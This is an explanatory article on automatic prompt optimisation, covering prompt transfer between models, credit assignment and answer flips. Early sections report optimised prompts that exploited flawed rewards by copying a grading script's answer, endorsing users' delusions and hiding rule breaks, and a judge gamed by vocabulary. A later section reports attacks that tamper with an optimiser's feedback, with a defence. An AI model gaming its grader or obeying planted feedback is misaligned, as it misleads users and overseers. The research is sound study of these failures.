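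Long prompts are harder to check, since many of their instructions have no effect on the score. Biddulph and Carroll shortened theirs by deleting segments and retesting. On all three tasks, this could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the shorter versions still stated the exploit. One prompt shrank from 742 characters to 208, and its reward fell from 0.90 to 0.87.

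### When the text misleads

Some prompts cause an exploit without describing it. In most of the cases that Biddulph and Carroll found, Gemini had deleted the main instruction but left a trace of it. A prompt that described the model as a "logic engine" for interacting with a grading script made the model copy the script's answer more often. Another prompt recommended words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience.

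Instructions can also conflict. An early word-chain prompt prohibited weak links and required exactly three words. The model usually kept to three words and included a weak link without mentioning it.

A prompt also doesn't need to mention what the model already does. In that early version of the task, the request for self-criticism was milder, and Qwen rarely criticised itself whatever the prompt. The optimised prompts therefore didn't need to discourage self-criticism, and someone reading them would have found nothing wrong.

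Conversely, 30 of the 56 exam-question prompts that produced few exploits still described one. Most of these involved a fake earlier answer that the model was supposed to repeat, but the user's message told it not to anchor on that answer. Qwen did not always follow the prompt over the user. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the user's instruction, one prompt's reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

A prompt that harms performance can be as hard to spot as one that exploits the reward. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA with the reward reversed and found a prompt about honey and dolphins that cut accuracy from 76% to 10%, although every sentence in it looks harmless.

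*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes another prompt change that an ordinary reader would struggle to evaluate. A model judge checked whether a defect-identification system's explanations were sound. After a prompt revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. An instruction to use certain terms looks like a matter of style, and only a second measurement, which the search had not optimised, showed that the work was no better. Wahi argues more generally that a readable prompt makes the change easy to inspect but not its effect on the model, because one added line can alter behaviour a great deal and a long addition hardly at all.

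### Tampered feedback

The flawed rewards in these experiments came from the researchers, but an outsider could also corrupt the signal. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, compared two attacks on an optimiser that is itself a language model. One plants misleading text in the task inputs, and the other tampers with the feedback on the outputs. The researchers measured the share of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

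Tampered feedback did much more damage than tampered inputs alone, raising the attack success rate by up to 48 percentage points. A fake reward, which an attacker can supply without access to the real grader, raised it by 23 points. Zhao and colleagues reduced this increase to 7 points with a simple defence called highlighting, which marks off the input text so that the optimiser model can distinguish it from genuine feedback. The defence did not make the system less useful.

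This matters for methods such as GEPA because anyone who can write to a source of their feedback, such as a manual, may be able to influence the optimised prompt.

### Prompts moved to another model

Testing a prompt on a second model gives further evidence of whether it contains facts about the task, which hold for any model, or corrections for the first model's habits, which may not help another. Two studies that ran this test got opposite results.

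Agrawal and colleagues ran, without changes, the prompts that GEPA had found with Qwen3 8B on GPT-4.1 Mini. Across the six benchmarks, the transferred prompts scored an average of 9.0 points higher than the unoptimised ones, about three-quarters of the gain from running GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. They also beat the prompts that MIPROv2 and TextGrad had found on that model.

Half of the total gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose by 27.7 points. PUPA gained 11.5 points and HoVer 8.3. On HoVer, the transferred prompts beat those optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini. The other three benchmarks gained 1 to 3 points each.

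Marchenko and Somov took the four prompts that had significantly improved Gemma 3 12B's results on the group where it initially did worst, and tested them on two other models. This group was Amharic comments in the toxicity task and the "verbatim" genre in MultiNLI. The two models were about as accurate as Gemma with the seed prompt and mostly did poorly on the same groups. The table gives the change in accuracy on the initially worst group, in points.

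| Prompt | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic, GEPA (one run) | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| Amharic, GEPA (another run) | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| MultiNLI "verbatim", APE | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| MultiNLI "verbatim", GEPA | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

None of the gains on Gemma carried over to the other models. Three of the four MultiNLI results on those models were significant losses, and every prompt's effect on Gemma differed significantly from its effect on each of the other models. The winner's curse would shrink a gain on a new model, but would not turn it into a significant loss. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the prompts had adapted to Gemma's particular errors.

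### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is what the prompts contain. GEPA's prompts for HotpotQA describe a search system that works the same way whichever model writes the queries. GEPA's seed prompts were also single lines that left out information any model would need.

In the classification tasks, the model could already recognise toxic comments, and the prompt mostly changed its threshold for labelling a comment toxic. That threshold differs between models. Marchenko and Somov ran 25 CivilComments prompts on both Gemma and GPT-4o mini and measured how each prompt shifted the balance between the two classes. The measurements were almost free of noise on both models, yet the correlation between the two models' shifts was only 0.28.

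On Gemma, the Amharic prompts did more than change how strict the model was. One of them caught more toxic comments than any simple change in strictness did at about the same rate of false alarms. On the other two models, neither Amharic prompt did better than the seed prompt or the simple changes in strictness.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), another classification study, found a similar result. It moved optimised prompts between models on 400 difficult examples in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points, and about 90% of individual answers were the same as without the transferred prompt.

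*APO-DD* (2026) comes closest to a direct test, because it optimised two parts of the same prompt separately. The task was to separate the intertwined conversations in a group chat. One search optimised the task instructions for Qwen3.5 9B, and another optimised the layout of the chat in the prompt. On Gemma 4 12B, the optimised instructions did at least as well as the seed. The optimised layout did worse in most of the versions tested, so a layout that works well for one model may not suit another.

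A 28-point improvement can shrink considerably on another model and still be useful, while a gain of 3 to 6 points on a single group can easily disappear. The coin-flip study found that the tasks with room for improvement differed between Claude Haiku and Amazon Nova Lite, so a prompt that fixes one model's weakness may not help another. The Web of Lies rule would probably help only a model that, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answers "unknown" too often.

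Most other transfer results lie between the two extremes. *No Loss, No Gain* optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five BIG-Bench Hard tasks and ran them on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The optimised prompts usually beat the initial ones, but by less than on DeepSeek, and a few did worse. On chess puzzles, Lesort and colleagues found that transfer depended on the pair of models. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), prompts that the paper's method optimised for three other models that read images were tested on Qwen3.5 4B. They beat a prompt that TextGrad optimised directly for Qwen3.5 4B by 1.2 to 2.8 points, and the prompt that the paper's method optimised for that model did better still.

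A transferred prompt can also fail badly. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tuned prompts for correcting grammar with as few edits as possible, and scored them with a measure that penalises wrong corrections more than missed ones. Qwen3 8B scored 50.7 before optimisation, 52.3 with its own optimised prompt, and 23.6 with the prompt tuned for a Gemini model, because it missed far more errors. Strict advice against unnecessary edits may help a model that corrects too much but cause one that already corrects too little to miss even more errors.

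These studies differ in their tasks, seed prompts and models, so they can't prove that a prompt's contents determine whether it works on other models. But a user can test a particular prompt cheaply. Marchenko and Somov spent less than $2.50 per benchmark to run the relevant prompts on a second model.

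## Feedback applied to a whole prompt at once

A long optimised prompt can contain rules that help, rules that do nothing and rules that do harm, but a search gives the whole prompt a single score. Most optimisers also rewrite the prompt whole, so one update may change any number of sentences. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) objects that rewriting the whole prompt makes it hard to tell which parts affected the score. Whole-prompt rewriting also prevents the search from freezing a part that already works, such as the output format.

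### One score for many rules

Suppose the library is improving the prompt a model uses to send each message to the loans, events or buildings team. One update adds three rules, and nobody has measured each rule's effect on accuracy separately.

| New rule | True effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Send reports of anything broken to buildings. | +4 |
| Send every question about a date to events. | −3 |
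| Send requests to renew a book to loans. | +2 |
| All three together | +3 |

The second rule does harm because borrowers often ask when a book is due back. The search measures a gain of 3 points and accepts the update, although deleting the second rule would have raised the gain to 6. The harm can't be inferred from the total, because three rules worth +1 each would also add up to 3, as would rules worth +10, −5 and −2.

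Later versions of the prompt inherit the harmful rule unless some failure draws attention to it. A search can also lose good rules. If the third rule had been worth −2, the whole update would have scored −1, and the search would have rejected it, losing the rule about broken things, which was worth 4 points. The optimiser model may also drop or blur a sound sentence while rewriting the text around it.

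The example assumes that the effects of rules add up, but a rule may help only when another rule is also present. Zhang and colleagues found almost no interaction between the prompts of two modules in their "coin flip" study, but they did not test whether sentences within one prompt interact.

### The cost of testing each rule

The direct remedy is to delete one rule at a time and run the task again. If $S(\pi)$ is the score of the prompt and $\pi\setminus u_k$ is the prompt without rule $u_k$, the effect of the rule is

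$$S(\pi)-S(\pi\setminus u_k)$$

Testing 20 rules on 100 questions each takes 2,000 rollouts, more than the 1,839 that GEPA used for its entire search on each of its two mathematics benchmarks. The results also apply only to the current prompt, so the search would have to repeat at least part of the test after each prompt update.

A hundred questions are also too few to measure effects of this size. If deleting a rule changes the result on 10% of questions, the measured effect has a standard error of about 3.2 points, as large as the effects in the example. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points takes about 440 questions per rule, or nearly 9,000 rollouts for 20 rules. Melcer and colleagues ran a deletion test on the eight sections of their Web of Lies prompt, but only to explain one finished prompt, not at every step of a search.

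*Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) describes a cheaper version, which deletes segments only on questions that the current prompt got wrong. It splits the prompt at headings, list items and similar markers, then uses a model to merge short fragments and divide overlong sentences. In round $t$, segment $u_k$ receives the score

$$s_k^{(t)}=\lambda\, s_k^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_t|}\sum_{(x,a)\in\mathcal{E}_t}\big[L(\pi\setminus u_k;x,a)-L(\pi;x,a)\big]$$

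Here $\mathcal{E}_t$ is the set of failed questions, and $L$ is the loss, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much of the previous round's score carries over. The method then writes feedback for only four segments.

If 20 of the 100 questions fail, testing 20 segments on only those questions takes 400 rollouts instead of 2,000. But the prompt already has the maximum loss of 1 on each of these questions, so the score can only be zero or negative. The test can show that a rule causes errors, but not whether the same rule prevents errors on other questions. The rule about dates might look harmful even if it sorted many more messages correctly than incorrectly. The task model also answers with some randomness, so a few of the failures would become successes on a second run, whichever segment was missing.

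### How much of the prompt one update changes

The argument is strongest when each update changes many sentences. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* measured how much each update changed in prompts with five fixed sections (role, context, task details, constraints and output format). GPT-5, which wrote the revisions, changed an average of 4.3 sections in the first round and only 1.3 in the second and third rounds.

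The first rewrite is therefore the hardest to analyse, and in many searches it produces most of the improvement. Later rewrites are narrower, but a single section can still contain a dozen instructions. On one legal task, the first two rounds turned a one-sentence section into a six-step procedure.

### Which edits go with gains and losses

Researchers can estimate the effects of edits without deletion tests by collecting many updates from real searches and looking for patterns. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) gathered 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2 and 17,708 from TextGrad and GEPA, across five models and 11 benchmarks. For each pair, they recorded the change in accuracy on a fixed set of questions.

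They described the edits in several ways. GPT-4o rated each prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, such as clarity and redundant information. A program counted words, sentences and the like, and another program looked for typical phrases in the newly inserted text. The main analysis then compared updates that contained a certain kind of edit with updates that did not:

$$\bar Y_{\text{with}}-\bar Y_{\text{without}},\qquad \bar Y_g=\frac{\sum_{i\in g}w_i\,Y_i}{\sum_{i\in g}w_i}$$

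$Y_i$ is the change in accuracy in update $i$, and $\bar Y_g$ is its weighted average over group $g$, which is either the updates with the edit or those without it. The weights $w_i$ make the two groups similar in features of the earlier prompt, such as its length and room for improvement. Four associations in the MIPROv2 data remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Kind of edit | Tasks | Difference in gain, in points |
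|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant text | Joining the last letters of words | −6.0 |
| More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning | Joining the last letters of words | +6.2 |
| Inserted reminders, such as "make sure to" and "do not" | Arithmetic | −10.3 |
| Inserted requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |

The first two findings rest on a single dataset. The one about redundant text also conflicts with a second measure, since prompts that grew longer on the same task tended to gain accuracy. The finding about self-monitoring has better support, because updates that added words about reasoning also tended to gain accuracy on this task, both in the MIPROv2 data and in the rougher check on TextGrad and GEPA.

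The arithmetic result comes mostly from MultiArith, where the unadjusted loss was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 points on GSM8K. Accuracy with the unoptimised prompts already averaged about 97% on the arithmetic problems, so almost any change could only lower the score. Gong and Wen point out that optimisers may also add reminders when a search is already going badly. Requests for brevity were associated with losses on both logic benchmarks.

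These comparisons are meant to separate the effects of individual edits, but the weights can't do so when an optimiser makes several edits at once. In about a quarter of the pairs, the optimiser added both a reminder and a request for step-by-step reasoning. On arithmetic, the step-by-step phrases that optimisers inserted were associated with a loss of 4.8 points, which was not significant. But when Gong and Wen themselves added a carefully structured step-by-step request to a small model's prompt, its accuracy on 25 GSM8K questions rose from 28% to 60%. Patterns in optimisers' edits are therefore a poor guide to what one well-written edit would do. A score built from these associations also did worse than chance at predicting whether optimisation would succeed on a kind of task left out of the data.

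### Answers that flip from right to wrong

If good rules get lost, some questions that the old prompt answered correctly should fail under the new one. An average score hides this. Let $R$ be the number of answers that change from wrong to right and $G$ the number that change from right to wrong. Then

$$\text{net change}=R-G,\qquad \text{churn}=R+G$$

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* counted both after up to three rounds of revision. The table shows six of its nine combinations of benchmark and task model. In the hearsay task, the model decides whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. The PUPA figures here are the share of requests handled well enough, whereas GEPA's results give an average score.

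| Benchmark | Task model | Test accuracy, seed to final | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 44.7% to 71.1% | 10 | 0 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.9% to 66.7% | 12 | 2 |
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4o Mini | 75.1% to 77.2% | 31 | 23 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 71.4% to 73.5% | 7 | 6 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4o Mini | 71.4% to 69.4% | 8 | 9 |
| AIME-2025 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.3% to 50.0% | 3 | 4 |

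On the hearsay task, the number of correct answers out of 49 changed by one with each model, but 13 answers flipped between right and wrong with one model and 17 with the other. In five of the nine combinations, the number of flips was at least five times the net change. Randomness in the answers explains only part of this. Rerunning an unchanged prompt on IFBench changed one of 42 answers, while GPT-4o Mini's optimised prompt changed ten.

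The large gains, on PUPA and IFBench, came with few losses. On both benchmarks, the new prompt supplied something the old one lacked, such as a systematic way to remove private details. Gains and losses were both common where the model already did fairly well and the new prompt mainly changed how it reasoned.

Some edits also fixed only the questions that the optimiser model had read. The average gain was 7.9 points on validation but 5.2 on the test, and the gap was widest on the hearsay task with GPT-4.1 Mini. There, a six-step procedure raised validation accuracy from 76% to 96% but produced only one more correct answer on the test.

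Flips show that a new prompt does worse on some questions, but not which sentence is responsible. The cause could be a missing rule, a reworded rule or a distracting new one. There is more direct evidence that useless rules accumulate. Biddulph and Carroll, for example, deleted more than half of an optimised prompt with little loss of reward. *STEVE* prints a prompt for general yes-or-no questions that had gone through 12 rounds of criticism with no check on new versions. The prompt tells the model to decide which TV shows, films, specials and spin-offs count as someone's projects, an instruction that probably came from one training question.

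### Assigning credit in words

An optimiser model that reads traces has more evidence than the score, which is all the argument so far has considered. Suppose the task model sends "When is my book due back?" to the events team and writes that it did so because the message asks about a date. A reader of that trace can attribute the mistake to the rule about dates after one failure, without a deletion test. GEPA relies on this kind of inference, and its largest gains came on tasks where the feedback specified what was missing.

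The inference depends on the quality of the explanation, and optimiser models' explanations are often guesses. Ma and colleagues found that, on most tasks, criticism based on invented errors worked about as well as criticism based on real ones. The decisive rule in Melcer and colleagues' Web of Lies prompt came from a critic's false statement about the puzzles.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* tested whether better evidence leads to better credit assignment. From the second round on, GPT-5 received a report listing every question that its last edit had fixed or broken, along with the old text of the changed sections, and had to work out which change had caused which result. In comparison runs, it received only the current successes and failures. Each version had five runs, all starting from the same first-round prompt for the hearsay task.

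An average of 3.1 of the 25 training answers flipped per round with the report, compared with 5.2 without it ($p=0.024$, not corrected for multiple tests). The net gain per round was almost the same, at 0.3 questions with the report and 0.2 without. Test accuracy fell by 5.3 points with the report and 5.7 without it. The report apparently helped the optimiser model avoid turning right answers wrong, but it didn't help it write a better prompt. The test covers one task and one task model, and the runs with the report also had extra instructions.

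In an earlier experiment on the same legal task, accuracy on 64 test questions rose from 68.8% to 95.3% when the optimiser model, GPT-5, could read those questions as feedback, and to 73.4% when it could not. GPT-5 could evidently connect failures to fixes for questions it had seen, but its fixes helped much less on other questions. This suggests that the hard part is stating a rule that also works on unseen ones.

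### Criticising one section or editing one entry

The simplest remedy for lost rules is to limit what an update may touch. Sharma and Henley's method, Modular Prompt Optimization, divides the prompt into the five sections that *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* later adopted and keeps that structure fixed. In each round, a critic model suggests an improvement to each section separately, with the rest of the prompt as context:

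$$\Delta s^{(k)}=\mathcal{C}\big(s^{(k)},\ \pi\setminus s^{(k)}\big)$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is section $k$ and $\mathcal{C}$ is the critic. The method adds each suggestion to its own section, and a model then removes repetitions. Two small open models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from MMLU.

| Benchmark | Task model | Unoptimised | TextGrad | Section by section |
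|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Llama 3 8B | 75.0 | 75.6 | 79.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | Mistral 7B | 70.7 | 70.3 | 73.0 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 8B | 57.2 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 53.8 | 53.7 | 55.5 |

Working section by section beat TextGrad by 1.8 to 5.1 points, but better credit assignment may not be the reason. The critic's formula includes neither scores nor wrong answers, so the critic has no evidence of what caused a failure. The method may improve a plain prompt just by elaborating it, as Melcer and colleagues' requests for a better prompt did on some tasks. TextGrad was also a weak baseline, since it did worse than no optimisation in three of the four comparisons.

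The step that removes repetitions can lose content too. Sharma and Henley illustrate their method with a prompt that contains three rules about mathematical notation, physical concepts and very large numbers. The final version still contains the instruction to follow the "rules to stick to", but not the three rules. It also ends with the opening words of an answer to the first question.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) works with smaller units. It keeps the lessons from past runs as an itemised list, which the optimiser edits entry by entry. In the library's case, a failure with a due date would change one entry:

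- Before: Send every question about a date to events.
- After: Send questions about the date of a talk or club to events, and questions about due dates to loans.

Every other entry stays exactly as it was.

This design is meant to avoid a problem that arises when a model repeatedly rewrites a long text. *Agentic Context Engineering* describes a case on AppWorld, where agents complete tasks in simulated apps. As the accumulated notes grew, a model that had to rewrite them in full compressed them into a much shorter summary, and performance dropped sharply. The paper calls this context collapse. It also describes brevity bias, a tendency for optimisation to produce short, generic prompts.

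The prompt about TV shows and films had the opposite fault, too much detail. The two findings are compatible, because an agent in AppWorld needs many specific facts about the apps, while the yes-or-no questions have little in common beyond their format. Editing individual entries protects a good rule from accidental deletion, but it doesn't show which entries are useless. The whole list still gets one score, and a model has to judge from the failures which entry to change.

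### Checking new versions against old successes

*STEVE* accepts that an update may break things and tests for it. In each of 12 steps, the optimiser model reads four questions that the current prompt got wrong and writes three new prompts. The task model runs each new prompt on those four questions and on 20 that the seed prompt had answered correctly. The search accepts a new prompt only if

$$I>\lambda_t R,\qquad \lambda_t=1.5+0.1\,t$$

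where $I$ is the rise in accuracy on the four failures, $R$ is the fall in accuracy on the 20 old successes, and $t$ is the number of the step, starting from 0. At the end, a separate validation set decides which of the accepted versions to return.

Suppose a new prompt fixes one of the four failures and breaks three of the 20 old successes. Then $I=0.25$ and $R=0.15$. At the first step the test compares 0.25 with $1.5\times0.15=0.225$ and accepts the prompt. If the current prompt gets 80% of all questions right, the expected change in its accuracy is

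$$0.2\times0.25-0.8\times0.15=-0.07$$

or a loss of 7 points. At this level of accuracy, $\lambda$ would have to be 4 to weigh both sides correctly, and in 12 steps it rises only to 2.6. The test therefore stops the most destructive updates but lets some harmful ones through, and the final validation has to catch them.

The experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the task model and three stronger models to write the prompts. Averaged over ten tasks, STEVE scored more than 15 points above the seed prompt and 3.5 points above REVOLVE, the best rival method, which shows the optimiser model how answers have changed over time. Removing the check on old successes lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on StrategyQA (the yes-or-no questions) and 3.5 on object counting.

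Those losses are about the size of the noise on test sets of 100 questions or fewer. On counting objects, accuracy was 92.0% with a check on five old successes, 95.7% with 20 and 91.0% with 40. A real effect of the check would be unlikely to rise and then fall like this.

Larger tests with GPT-5.4 Mini as the task model showed smaller differences. STEVE scored 98.3% on 1,009 school mathematics problems, against 98.2% for TextGrad, and 32.5% on 800 programming problems, against 32.0%. STEVE led by 8 and 10 points on harder versions of two puzzle tasks. A run on counting objects took 2,298 rollouts, more than the deletion test of 20 rules would need.

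STEVE also draws criticism only from wrong answers. In one example, an update based on a wrong answer raised accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%, while an update based on a correct answer lowered it to 38.5%. A version that drew criticism from all the training questions scored 1.4 to 5.1 points below the version without the check. However, its three scores exactly match those reported for TextGrad, so it is probably TextGrad itself, which differs from STEVE in other ways too.

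### Pooling criticism that conflicts

Different failures can call for opposite changes. One misrouted message might lead to a criticism that all questions about money should go to loans, and the next, about the price of a concert ticket, to a criticism that they should go to events. A search that follows each criticism in turn may keep reversing its changes. *C-MOP* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects the criticisms from all rounds and groups them by meaning. Each criticism's weight shrinks by a tenth in every later round, and a group's weight is the sum of its members' weights. The optimiser model then rewrites the prompt to address the criticisms with the most weight.

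Suppose the search is in its fourth round. The criticism that the prompt ignores ticket prices came up in rounds 1, 2 and 4, so its weight is $0.9^3+0.9^2+1=2.54$. The criticism that money always means loans came up only in round 3, so its weight is 0.9. The first criticism gets priority, although each occurrence of either one counted as 1 in the round where it appeared.

From a batch of 128 questions, the method picks typical failures, typical successes, and pairs of very similar questions where the task model got one right and the other wrong. Such a pair can show the optimiser model which distinction the prompt gets wrong.

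C-MOP averaged 82.1 over three benchmarks, with one open Qwen model doing the tasks and another writing the prompts. PromptWizard, the best rival, averaged 80.5, and ProTeGi averaged 78.7. C-MOP beat ProTeGi by 6 points on Liar, the fact-checking task, and by half a point on GSM8K. In a test on Liar and BIG-Bench Hard, removing the pool of past criticism lowered C-MOP's average from 75.4 to 72.2. Keeping the pool but not grouping the criticism gave 71.8, so the pool alone did not help.

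Yan and colleagues wrote one prompt for all 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where criticism is especially likely to conflict. The optimiser model still rewrites the whole prompt each time. Pooling the criticism makes the reason for a change more reliable, but the effect of each changed sentence is as hard to measure as before.

### Sending feedback to the right step

In a system with several modules, an update can fail because the feedback goes to the wrong module. GEPA revises one module at a time, in turn, whether or not that module is at fault. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TextResNet*, describe problems that can arise when TextGrad passes criticism backwards through the modules. Suppose the library assistant answers with the wrong branch's hours. If the query module caused the error, the criticism may be too vague by the time it reaches that module, and the answer module may instead be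 revised to guess the hours. If the answer module caused the error, the criticism may still reach the query module and change a prompt that was working.

In TextResNet, a model decides at each module whether a fault arose there, in an earlier step, or both. If the fault is local, the method changes that module's prompt and sends a stop signal backwards. If it came from an earlier step, the feedback passes back through the module without changing its prompt. Each module adds its output to the earlier text instead of replacing it, so the model can see what each one contributed when it makes this decision.

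The search then chooses which module to revise. If $\rho_k$ is the number of local complaints about module $k$ since its last revision, the chance of choosing it is

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{\rho_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the search favours the module with the most complaints. With three complaints about the query module, one about the answer module and $\tau=1$, the search revises the query prompt 88% of the time.

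| Method | HotpotQA | Programming (BigCodeBench) | Medical questions (PubMedQA) | Database search (STARK-PRIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised, step by step | 33.9 | 34.2 | 57.3 | 39.8 |
| TextGrad | 24.9 | 35.7 | 57.0 | 41.3 |
| DSPy with MIPRO | 44.9 | 33.8 | 60.3 | 41.4 |
| TextResNet | 46.2 | 37.9 | 60.3 | 41.8 |

TextResNet beat TextGrad by 21 points on HotpotQA, where the system has five steps and TextGrad did worse than leaving it unoptimised. TextResNet had a clear lead over MIPRO only on programming. MIPRO is an earlier version of MIPROv2 and does not pass criticism backwards.

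Huang and colleagues added the parts one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the gain on HotpotQA. Appending to earlier text instead of replacing it added 7.3 points, separating local faults from earlier ones added 4.5, the stop signals added 1.0, and choosing which module to revise by its complaints added 8.5. Blocking misdirected feedback therefore contributed little by itself, and using the same information to decide what to revise next helped more.

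They also tested the fault-finding by shuffling the first module's outputs, so that later modules received text about a different question. The model that judged the last module attributed the fault to an earlier step in 96% of cases. Irrelevant text is easy to spot, but a summary with one missing name would be harder. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (2026) also uses credit signals to guide prompt changes in multi-agent systems, and reports higher accuracy than a search that treats the system as a black box.

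### When the prompt is not at fault

Sometimes rewording a prompt can't fix a failure. If the library assistant searches once and the answer depends on two pages, adding rules to the prompt won't help. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam et al., 2026) uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for such cases. The agent runs the system, records the output of every step and sorts the failures by likely cause. It changes the prompts first. If that stops helping and the evidence points to the system's design, it may change a setting or add a step. A second agent checks each change for leaked answers and broken rules before the system runs again.

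Kassianik and colleagues compared FAPO with GEPA on six benchmarks and three task models. FAPO scored higher in 15 of the 18 combinations, and its average lead over all 18 was 14.1 points. Most of that lead comes from HoVer and IFBench, where it averaged 33.8 points. On these two benchmarks the agent changed the system itself. On HoVer it added a fourth and sometimes a fifth search to the original three. On IFBench it added code that enforces the constraints on the output, and GPT-4.1 Mini scored 93.7, against 54.8 with GEPA.

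On the other four benchmarks, where the agent changed only prompts, FAPO won nine of 12 comparisons with an average lead of 4.3 points and lost all three on AIME. The results for the redesigned systems also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 points over three runs for Gemma 3 12B on IFBench.

The large gains on HoVer and IFBench give context for GEPA's own improvements there. Prompt rules can partly make up for a missing search or a missing word-counting program, by describing what to search for or reminding the model to count words. A prompt optimiser can only add more such rules, whatever the cause of the failure.

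### How equal the comparisons were

Five of these remedies have results against a method that edits whole prompts. Each comparison differs in more than the remedy itself.

| Study | Compared with | Same on both sides | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Henley | TextGrad | Task models and benchmarks | Number of model calls and repeat runs not reported |
| *STEVE* | TextGrad, REVOLVE | Models, seed prompt, 12 steps | STEVE uses about 72 more rollouts per step |
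| Yan and colleagues | ProTeGi, PromptWizard and others | Both models, three runs each | C-MOP also selects its training cases differently |
| Huang and colleagues | TextGrad, MIPRO | Modules and data | TextResNet also changes how modules pass on text |
| Kassianik and colleagues | GEPA | Starting system, prompts, task models and data | FAPO may change the system, and a different agent runs the search |

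STEVE and C-MOP come closest to equal conditions. Their best evidence comes from ablations, which isolate the effects of checking old successes and pooling criticism. Each effect was around 2 to 3 points. Both methods rewrite the whole prompt, so their results don't show how well smaller edits work.

None of the five studies varied only the amount of text that an update may change. A direct test would give the same criticism and number of rollouts to two searches, one that rewrites the whole prompt and one that can edit only one rule. It would also count the answers that flip from right to wrong, since the average score could rise equally in both searches.
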